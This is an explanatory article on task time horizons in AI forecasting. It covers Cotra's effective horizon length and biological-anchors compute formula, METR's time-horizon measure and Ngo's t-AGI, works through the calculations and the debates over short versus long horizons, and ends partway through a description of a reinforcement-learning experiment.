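# Task time horizons in AI timeline models and their relation to real-world autonomy

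## What does the horizon of a task mean, and why do forecasters use it?

Researchers who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often grade tasks by their length, which they call a horizon. The word covers several quantities. Suppose a web shop sometimes charges its customers twice, and a software engineer who has never seen the code needs four hours to find and fix the bug. Those four hours are the task's human time, the time a skilled person needs. An AI system might fix the same bug in twenty minutes or give up after five. Its run time is how long it works by the clock before it stops or a person steps in. Horizon can also mean how long an AI must work before it gets useful feedback, which matters to a developer who wants to train an AI on such bugs. The AI has to complete the whole job if the only feedback is a verdict on the finished repair, but it waits only seconds or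 minutes if a test program checks every edit.

In the forecasting literature, "horizon" first meant the wait for feedback. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named this the effective horizon length in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Training a model, here a neural network, means adjusting a huge number of values inside it in small steps, and each step needs some evidence about which direction is an improvement. Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it helped or hurt. *Beyond the last horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes this definition. The unit is the subjective second, which is the amount of a model's processing that corresponds to one second of human thought.

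In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave examples of how long it can take to get a single data point on performance. A language model's guess at the next word of a text is scored immediately. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may act for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. A person can spend an hour on a hard college maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. In natural selection, it takes years for an animal to reproduce or fail to.

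Cotra distinguished the wait for feedback from noise. A model that labels photographs and gets feedback on only half of its guesses needs more photographs, but it can process them all in parallel. To make coffee, by contrast, somebody has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait for it to boil and pour, in that order, before there is a cup to judge. A designer can shorten the wait by rewarding each step in the right direction. The effective horizon length therefore depends on how people set up the training as well as on the task, and the four-hour bug could have an effective horizon of a few seconds or several hours.

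Forecasters care about a task's horizon because training on longer tasks costs more money. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale, and points out that a million tries at an hour-long task cost more than a million tries at a one-second task. The usual measure of that cost is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In Cotra's formula, training compute rises in proportion to the effective horizon length, so the longer the horizon, the later somebody can afford the training. Forecasters call a prediction of such dates a timeline. Karnofsky cautions that many long tasks break up into short ones, so a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay without ever having trained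 on whole essays.

The other common horizon describes what AI systems can do after training. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures it on agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results so that it can take many steps toward a goal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's time horizon as the time humans take to do the tasks that the agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take humans four hours, as the double-charging bug does.

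That figure measures human labour, not the agent's run time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly separates the two, noting that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. In a later note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa described the time horizon as the serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that answers customers' emails around the clock for a week has a run time of a week, though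 each task may be only a few minutes long.

The human time for a task also depends on who does it. The engineer who wrote the web shop's code might find the double charge in half an hour. METR times skilled professionals who lack that background, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

### Why length became a common scale

Older AI tests report the percentage of correct answers, and percentages from different tests can't be compared. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an exam that covers subjects from history to international law. When it came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. By 2025 a leading model had passed 90%, which left little room for improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers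 have since written harder exams, but they have no obvious way to express how much harder those exams are. Kwa and colleagues similarly complained that no single exam usefully compares GPT-2, a model from 2019, with models released six years later.

Human completion time puts very different tasks on one scale, at least in principle, because any task a person can do takes some amount of time. Among the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes a programmer eight hours. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step doubles the length, a two-second task and a task of two working days are only about fifteen steps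 apart.

The unit also needs little explaining. A score of 62% on an exam means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the exam, but most readers can understand four hours of an engineer's work as an amount of time and money. That probably helps explain why Wall Street investors study METR's chart alongside AI researchers, as The Indian Express reports in *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR was still computing time horizons in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, although the rest of that title warns that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

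A sceptical essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, calls the hoped-for measure an "omnibenchmark", a single measure for roughly any model on roughly any task. This would require tasks that take people longer to also be harder for AI, and some plainly aren't. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of finding information in texts that most people would need days to read, which AI systems do quickly. METR's rule about serial work excludes some of these cases, since many readers could divide up a long text. But the rule cannot guarantee that, among the remaining tasks, the longer ones are harder for AI.

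### Ngo's t-AGI

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023), which predates METR's measurements, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a sliding scale. A t-AGI is a system that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t per task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in images and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, a 1-month AGI at supervising large projects or founding a startup, and a 1-year AGI at basically everything. Ngo extends the notation to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any n people who work together for time t, and what Ngo usually means by superintelligence is a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

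The time limit t applies only to the people. Ngo confirms in the discussion under the post that the AI may take any amount of time, so t, like METR's time horizon, refers to human working time.

Ngo's first reason for grading by time is that staying coherent over a long stretch is very difficult. People still struggle with it, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it, and the longer an episode lasts, the further a language model gets from its training data. Ngo also repeats Cotra's point that training on long tasks takes more compute, and adds that it takes more real-world time, which leaves developers with fewer examples. This connects the effective horizon length to the time horizon. The wait for feedback in training would help explain why agents' time horizons are short, but only if agents can't learn long tasks from short tries.

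The strongest objection in the discussion came from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who compared two tasks that each take a month. One is summarising a 10,000-page book, and the other is designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Byrnes expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the lidar work would need entirely new algorithms because the designer spends the month building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo conceded that AI will not master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it will master them closer together in time than someone without the framework would expect. This claim is much weaker than the definition suggests at first sight, but evidence could still refute it.

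Another reader asked how to grade a system that matches what an expert can do in a second on some tasks and in a day on others. Using Ngo's phrase "most cognitive tasks" to decide would require a list of cognitive tasks, which he does not provide.

METR uses a narrow list of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This makes its time horizon measurable, but also different from Ngo's t. An agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours if it solves about half of the four-hour tasks in METR's suite. To be a 4-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, it would also have to outperform most lawyers, doctors and analysts given four hours for a task in their own field. Ngo's test also compares the AI with human experts, while METR judges every attempt against a fixed standard of success. On a task that most experts would fail in the time allowed, an AI could therefore beat them with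 poor work.

### From a horizon to a date, and to autonomy

For decades, forecasters have used computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would match the human brain in operations per second. Cotra's report added the computing power needed for training, which depends on the effective horizon length. In Cotra's calculation, a longer horizon makes the predicted date later. Forecasters who use METR's measure plot the time horizons of successive models, extend the line and read off when it will cross some length that matters, so a longer horizon means the date is closer.

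Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, reasoning that new employees start to be useful after about a month and citing Ngo's description of what a 1-month AGI could do. They concede in a footnote that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a 1-month AGI. Predicting a date from the horizon trend therefore assumes that the trend will continue and that the chosen length means what the forecaster thinks it means for the wider world. Opinions on this differ widely. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes that assessment and replies that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased.

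An agent that can do a week's worth of work may still not be able to work autonomously for a week, that is, to act toward a goal in the world without a person steering or correcting it. The inference from horizon to autonomy is more tempting and less often spelled out. In a METR task, somebody has already written the instructions, and a program checks the result. An engineer at the web shop might first have to notice that customers are complaining, decide that the double charge matters more than another fault, and ask a colleague how refunds work. A careless repair could also cost money.

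In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that a time horizon of three years could mean two things. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the project with no feedback at all. Kwa wrote that there was no right answer as to which, because METR had no tasks at the time in which an agent and a person go back and forth.

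## How does horizon length change the estimate of training compute?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many operations it would take to train one sufficiently capable model, and then the year in which a developer could afford them. The effective horizon length is a factor in the first estimate, and its value is very uncertain. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

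Cotra's working definition of transformative AI (TAI) is AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The anchors are quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, used to estimate what a model would require to do this.

### The formula

For a neural network of roughly the brain's power, Cotra calculates:

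training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K·P^α is the number of horizons the model must work through to set them. H·K·P^α is therefore the model's total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying it by F gives the number of operations.

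The estimate of F starts from the human brain, which has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), each firing about once a second. Cotra told Filan that the central estimate assigns one to ten operations to each firing, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in total. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model doesn't need to do everything a brain does, then multiplied it by about 100 because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The result is an F of 10¹⁶.

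Cotra counts F per subjective second, so a model does not have a higher F merely because it works fast. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's model by the research group Epoch AI, repeats the report's example of a language model that uses a thousand times as many operations per second as a brain but also reads a thousand times as fast. Its F is therefore about the same as the brain's.

Cotra derived P, the number of parameters, by dividing F by the number of operations per second that each parameter accounts for. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations in each pass through the input, and Cotra guessed that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second. For comparison, people speak about 2.5 words per second, and the fastest video-game players react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations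 per second for each parameter. Cotra settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The exponent α sets how fast data requirements grow with model size. If α is 1, a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much data, and if α is 0.8, it needs about 1.7 times as much. Rohin Shah, in a summary posted under the *Draft report on AI timelines*, explains how Cotra chose 0.8. Many theoretical results suggest 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* implies 1.39 for a wide range of problems. Cotra gave more weight to the language-model results because they concern the data a model needs to reach a target accuracy. The constant K fits the curve to models already trained.

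Most of this evidence comes from models that get feedback on every example. To cover tasks where feedback comes later, Cotra counts one whole effective horizon as one data point and keeps the same curve. This assumption makes training compute exactly proportional to H. Shah notes that fitting the curve to game-playing systems instead can change the result by about a factor of ten. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers it more likely than not that data grows in proportion to parameters, but disputes the large multiplier that Cotra's formula adds for the horizon.

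For a game-playing system, the effective horizon depends partly on a training setting called the discount factor, γ, which reduces the value of later rewards. Shah's summary gives the effective horizon as the length of the task or 1/(1 − γ) steps, whichever is shorter. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is at most 100 steps. Cotra told Filan that the settings used for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of about 7 seconds, and that by 2020 the settings for the strategy games Dota and StarCraft implied 5 to 10 minutes. Cotra expected horizons to keep growing as researchers moved to more realistic tasks, and so gave the horizon its own term instead of assuming that future tasks would resemble current ones.

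An error in F changes the estimate more than an equally large error in H, because a larger F also means more parameters and therefore more data. Multiplying F by 10 multiplies training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63, while multiplying H by 10 multiplies it by only 10. Cotra accordingly ranked the brain's computing power as the most important input and the horizon as the second, though the plausible values of H span nine orders of magnitude.

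### A worked example

The report applies the formula to a modest goal, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need several hours of play to get good at a new game, and Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. Cotra guessed that the model would have to be bigger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the calculation runs:

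- Horizons needed: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- Total experience: 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds
- Training compute: 10¹¹ × 2.3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The printed version of this calculation has 10¹¹ as the parameter count, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The report's stated total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP follows from 3 × 10⁹ parameters.

The model would play 65 billion one-hour sessions, or more than seven million years of games. At Cotra's optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training would cost about $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that would be worth so little.

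The horizon multiplies that cost by 3,600. If the designers could judge every second of play on its own, the same formula would give a cost of about $65,000. If it took a full day of play to tell whether one version of the model learned faster than another, the cost would be over $5 billion.

### Three ranges for a transformative model

Nobody knows which task would produce a transformative model, so Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. The distribution within each range is log-uniform, which means a horizon between 10 and 20 seconds is as likely as one between 100 and 200 seconds. The last column gives the probability Cotra assigned to each hypothesis.

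| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The report's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake. Cotra says that each of the three ranges spans three orders of magnitude and that the long one has a median of about a year. Both can be true only if the long range starts at a million seconds, or 1.7 weeks. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months.

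With F at 10¹⁶, the short-horizon median corresponds to about 30 million subjective years of experience and the long-horizon median to about 300 trillion. For comparison, GPT-3, the largest well-known language model when Cotra was writing, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

Moving H from 32 seconds to one year multiplies the formula's result by about a million, but the median compute in the table rises by a factor of ten million. Rounding may explain some of the gap, since Cotra gives the medians only roughly. The medians also come from probability distributions for F, P, K and α, so they need not equal the product of the median inputs. Shah, for example, got H × 10²⁹ FLOP by multiplying the medians, whereas Cotra's distributions centre on about H × 10³⁰. The K of 1,700 from the video-game example would give H × 6.5 × 10³⁰. Epoch AI's guide puts the short-horizon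 median at 10³² and the long-horizon median at 10³⁷, a difference of only a factor of 100,000. It seems safest to treat each median as accurate to within a factor of ten or so, which is still small compared with the effect of the horizon.

A long horizon also adds calendar time to training, which the formula leaves out. Developers can process many examples at once, and Cotra gave Filan the example of 100 million data points processed in 1,000 successive steps of 100,000 each. But if each data point takes a subjective year, the 1,000 steps take 1,000 subjective years, and the model would have to run 1,000 times faster than a person to finish within a year. Cotra expected that a long-horizon model would need to run thousands of passes per second during training.

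### When a task mixes several horizons

A realistic training task involves skills with very different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times per game, and a strategy that can be judged only by the final result. The H in the formula is then the average horizon across all data points, weighted by how many training requires at each length.

Cotra illustrates this with a simulated creature that has to work a complicated body and also choose a direction. Learning to move takes many data points, N, but each needs only one time step of feedback. Learning that left is the right way to go takes only a few data points, M, but the reward arrives after 10,000 steps. The effective horizon of the whole problem is:

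H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

The average is 11 steps if one data point in a thousand concerns the direction, and 101 if one in a hundred does. The average stays near the short end only if long data points are very rare. If 1% of the training data for a transformative model needed a horizon of one subjective year, the average would be 3.7 days even if the other 99% took no time, which is well inside the medium range. To keep the average at 32 seconds, no more than about one data point in a million could take a year.

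People who expect short horizons to dominate training compute think that a model learns most of its useful concepts by predicting what comes next, and needs very little extra training for anything with a longer horizon. Those who expect long horizons to dominate think that some important ability, most likely learning complex new skills efficiently, requires 1% or 10% of the training data to be at its own long horizon. Spreading the data evenly over all the orders of magnitude has nearly the same effect. If a tenth of the data points took one second, a tenth took ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, the average horizon would be about three and a half years.

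Cotra also describes a compromise in which the number of data points decays exponentially as the horizon gets longer. A fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, one second. The same fraction q of what remains has a horizon of ten seconds, the same fraction of the rest has a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. If whatever is left at the end goes to the longest horizon, the average is:

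H = q × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁸) + (1 − q)⁹ × 10⁹, where r = 10 × (1 − q)

This reproduces the report's two results, 4.4 years for q = 0.2 and 15 minutes for q = 0.8. The table adds two more values of q.

| q | Share of data with a 32-year horizon | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

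Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the estimated training compute by a factor of about 150,000. Even at q = 0.8, when four-fifths of the data points last one second, more than half of the average comes from the one data point in two million that lasts 32 years. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated such a share in 2020. Cotra at first leaned towards thinking that long horizons would dominate, but ended the investigation very uncertain. Cotra also concluded that differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines.

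### From compute to a date

The three horizon hypotheses carry 65% of the probability in Cotra's model. The rest goes to other ways of reading the biological evidence:

- The genome anchor (10%) also assumes a long horizon, about five subjective years on average, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸. Its median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, less than for the medium-horizon hypothesis, so a long horizon is affordable if few parameters depend on it.
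- The lifetime anchor (5%) starts from the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years. Its median is about 10²⁸ FLOP.
- The evolution anchor (10%) adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Each percentage is a subjective estimate of the chance that the hypothesis describes the way to train a transformative model with the least compute, using 2020 methods. Cotra judged it about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount of compute, or less, would be enough. Of those 80 points, 65 came from the four hypotheses that require less compute and 15 from the long-horizon hypothesis. Cotra also ruled out very small amounts of compute, since some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if they were enough. This removed about 10% of the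 short-horizon distribution and very little of the medium- and long-horizon ones.

Combining the hypotheses in these proportions gives a single probability distribution for the compute required, which Cotra told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra converts this distribution into dates by assuming three trends. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Progress in hardware and algorithms eventually levels off. The probability that somebody can train a transformative model in a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount of compute the largest training budget can buy that year.

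These rates determine how much a longer horizon delays the date. While all three trends continue, they improve affordability by about 1.3 doublings a year. A tenfold increase in H requires 3.3 doublings, so it delays the date by about two and a half years. After spending reaches its ceiling around 2040, the same increase adds about four years. A millionfold difference in compute therefore shifts the date by only a couple of decades.

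Under these assumptions, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025, and $1 billion about 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two and a half years, the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP becomes affordable around 2035. Raising H from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours, with everything else fixed, moves the date to about 2044, and raising it to one year moves it to about 2055. Cotra's published medians for the medium and long hypotheses differ by slightly more than the horizon alone explains, and give dates of about 2046 and 2060. These rough dates ignore the levelling off of hardware and algorithmic progress, which would delay the later ones further.

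According to Epoch AI's guide, the full model gives a probability of about 8% that transformative AI arrives before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 because the considerations outside the model seemed roughly to cancel out. The model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the training compute required exceeds even the evolution anchor.

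The median is not very sensitive to the exact weights. Cotra told Filan that it stayed fairly similar when all six anchors had equal weight, and also when only the three horizon hypotheses were used, equally weighted. Equal weights for all six did considerably change the probabilities for the next five and ten years, presumably because they more than triple the weight on the lifetime anchor, which has a very low compute estimate. Moving all the weight to one horizon would change the median much more, as the gap between 2035 and 2060 shows.

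Cotra considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that the report's probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. These versions change other inputs along with the horizon, so not all of the spread is due to H. Shah left out the genome anchor in the model, made a few other changes and got a median of about 2055. With its own inputs to the model, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period.

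Mistakes elsewhere in the formula can be converted from compute to years in the same way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that data needs to grow in direct proportion to parameters (an α of 1). A commenter on the paper calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would then need ten times more compute than Cotra's report assumed, and estimated that this would delay the date by a few years. Someone replied that the paper had also found a way to reach any given level of performance with less compute, which brings the date forward again.

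The conversion depends on how fast affordable compute grows. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a comparison with data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, a measure that combines spending, prices, algorithms and the length of training runs. Faster growth reduces the horizon's effect on the date. Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year until spending reaches its ceiling. If growth were fivefold instead, a horizon ten times longer would delay the date by less than a year and a half.

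## Must an AI be trained on very long tasks to become generally capable?

A generally capable AI has to be able to finish long tasks, but it is much less clear whether it has to learn this by attempting whole long tasks and waiting for the results. If it does, the formula in the previous section puts transformative AI a decade or two later than if feedback every few seconds is enough. Cotra gave arguments for both answers in 2020.

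### The case for long horizons

Cotra's argument starts from the premise that a transformative model would either take over a large share of existing jobs or make research go more than ten times faster. To take over jobs, it would have to learn new skills at work, as a new employee does. To speed up research that much, it would have to master unfamiliar fields with very little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Cotra thought that in both cases the model would need to learn new things about as efficiently as a person.

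Existing training methods are far from that. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players practise for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota agent on 7,000. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) made a fairer but still crude comparison in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They estimated that a hypothetical network of unlimited size would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level in a one-against-one version of Dota. Their networks started untrained, while people bring a lifetime of intuitions to the game, so the gap should be smaller for a network that has already learned something useful.

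Cotra suggested that people learn faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because they can reason about what a piece of information implies, whereas SGD applies the same rule to every example. Researchers had not made SGD dramatically more efficient in decades of use, and Cotra doubted that they would design a learning algorithm by hand that matched people. Cotra thought they were more likely to succeed through meta-learning, which uses SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. A developer would give the model an unfamiliar skill, let it practise, and then score it, so each data point would last as long as it takes to learn a skill.

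To estimate how long that might be, Cotra looked at evolution. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, tasks that natural selection never prepared them for. Cotra inferred that natural selection had improved the general ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. It might also take roughly several months or years to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. Cotra called this a naive default and said the real figure could be much lower.

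Training on very long tasks might involve putting several copies of a model into a simulated world, where they compete and cooperate for subjective years. OpenAI tried something similar on a very small scale with agents that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them. Alternatively, a model might work on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result.

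The step from evolution to training looks like the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection gets feedback only when animals reproduce, but a designer can test directly how well a model learns, using skills that take an afternoon to learn. Cotra also pointed out that meta-learning had not yet produced a model that could learn anything that takes a person more than a few minutes. This could be because the models were small and trained on short horizons, or because the whole approach is flawed.

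### The case for short horizons

A model can plausibly learn most of its useful concepts by predicting text, partly because good predictions depend on much more than the last few words. To predict the last chapter of a novel well, for example, a model has to keep track of who the characters are.

Training can also use human judgement instead of waiting for long-term results. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, although the benefit comes years later. Similarly, a model can imitate experts or learn from people's ratings of its behaviour. A second, smaller network can learn to predict those ratings and then score the model far more often than people could. Learning from ratings works only if the raters know which behaviour will have good results later. People usually know this about tooth-brushing, but much less often about the choice of a research project.

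Long reasoning may break down into short steps. A founder who decides to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of simple thoughts about the offer, the number of users and the chances of finding more. Cotra suggested training a model on such steps, letting it combine many of them into a decision, and then training it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in much the same way, by searching through possible moves and then training its network to imitate the result.

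Some skills may also generalise from short tasks to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any in its training data. Similarly, people make plans that extend well beyond one generation.

Other long-run skills may need very few examples. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's agent beat human players after training with a horizon of only about 2 minutes. Its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. This result is encouraging only for tasks where excellent short-run skill can make up for poor planning.

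Cotra had a reason to doubt that few examples would be enough in general. If a model needed only as many parameters as an animal's genome has bytes, as the genome anchor assumes, training one to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost two or three million dollars in 2020, rather than the $200 million in the previous section's example. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the idea.

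The wait for an outcome can also be shorter than it looks. A venture capitalist may not know for years whether an investment was good, but a model in that job would act only at the beginning. A simulation could play out the rest without running the model, and running the model is probably what takes the most compute.

Cotra expected developers to need time to build the tools for this, and thought they were more likely to get horizons down to a few subjective minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Cotra also thought that short-horizon models could automate more than 5% of paid work, or make it much more efficient. For customer service, Cotra suggested training a model on internet text, then on call transcripts, and finally by reinforcement learning on people's ratings. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's actions, which makes the model more likely to repeat them. Developers later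 built chatbots in much the same way.

### Objections from people who expected AI sooner

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, broadly accepted Cotra's method but put 50% on the short-horizon hypothesis, where Cotra had put 20%. One reason was how much GPT-3, a small and simple network, had learned from predicting text. It answered about half of a large set of exam questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter. Kokotajlo also argued that the brain seems to adjust itself about every second, so a short horizon might be all that a general learner needs. Kokotajlo was not persuaded by the evolutionary argument, noting that somebody in 1900 could have argued similarly that controlling an aeroplane would be very hard.

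Rohin Shah replied that the point about the brain confuses the learning method with the task. In Shah's view, the horizon is a property of the task and doesn't depend on how often the learner updates. A forecast must also account for working as a personal assistant being harder than summarising a text, and the horizon was the only quantity in Cotra's model that could represent this difference. But Shah agreed that a developer could train a model mostly on short-horizon prediction and then briefly on long tasks, which would keep the average horizon short. Shah gave this as an important reason for assigning 30% probability to short horizons.

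They also compared the model's results with all the weight on short horizons. Shah's median was then 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo's was 2031. The remaining ten-year gap came from their other inputs, which therefore mattered about as much as the dispute over horizons did for Shah.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether and expected AI earlier. He argued that the resources an evolved brain uses reveal very little about what a machine built on other principles would need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't tell us how much power an intelligent computer would draw. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods before anyone could afford the compute that the old ones required. If so, refining the horizon estimate is of little use,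 because a new method might learn without waiting for a task to end.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how the compute estimates relate to overall timelines. Cotra's estimate covers the methods of 2020, with a separate allowance for better algorithms. Others defended the result as a soft upper limit, because if a known method would work with a given amount of compute, a better one can only bring the date forward. That seems right, but it is a large concession, since a soft upper limit is not a central estimate.

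In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared. Alexander still thought Yudkowsky had been basically right to expect AI before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would replace them, and Alexander judged that the first had happened.

### An experiment with an adjustable horizon

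Hilton and colleagues directly tested Cotra's assumption that the experience a model needs grows in proportion to the horizon. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in three settings:

- Procgen, a collection of simple video games. They used three of them, CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, in easy and hard versions.
- The one-against-one version of Dota 2.
- MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which the agent had to label.

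Game scores are a poor measure of progress because they don't rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player needs some ability to aim and dodge to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. The researchers therefore measured an agent by the least compute with which any model of the same family could reach its score. On this measure, once the researchers excluded the early part of training, performance rose smoothly with model size and experience in all three settings. This gives some support to Cotra's use of the same kind of curve for reinforcement learning.

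The experiments did not precisely determine how steep the curve is. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the setting. In Cotra's formula, this corresponds to an α between about 0.25 and 1.5, a range that includes Cotra's 0.8 and most of the alternatives. Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values.

The amount of training needed varied much more. A model needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as a model of the same size needed on MNIST with the shortest horizon. Dota's longer horizon could explain this, but Dota also differs from labelling digits in many other ways.

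In the MNIST task, the researchers could change the horizon alone. The agent sees a random digit, names it and immediately gets one point if it is right. Each digit is unrelated to the one before, so the natural horizon is a single step. The researchers lengthened it by having the training algorithm also credit each point to earlier guesses. They set the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the guess that earned the point gets credit. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and the algorithm spreads the credit over hundreds of guesses that had no part in earning it.

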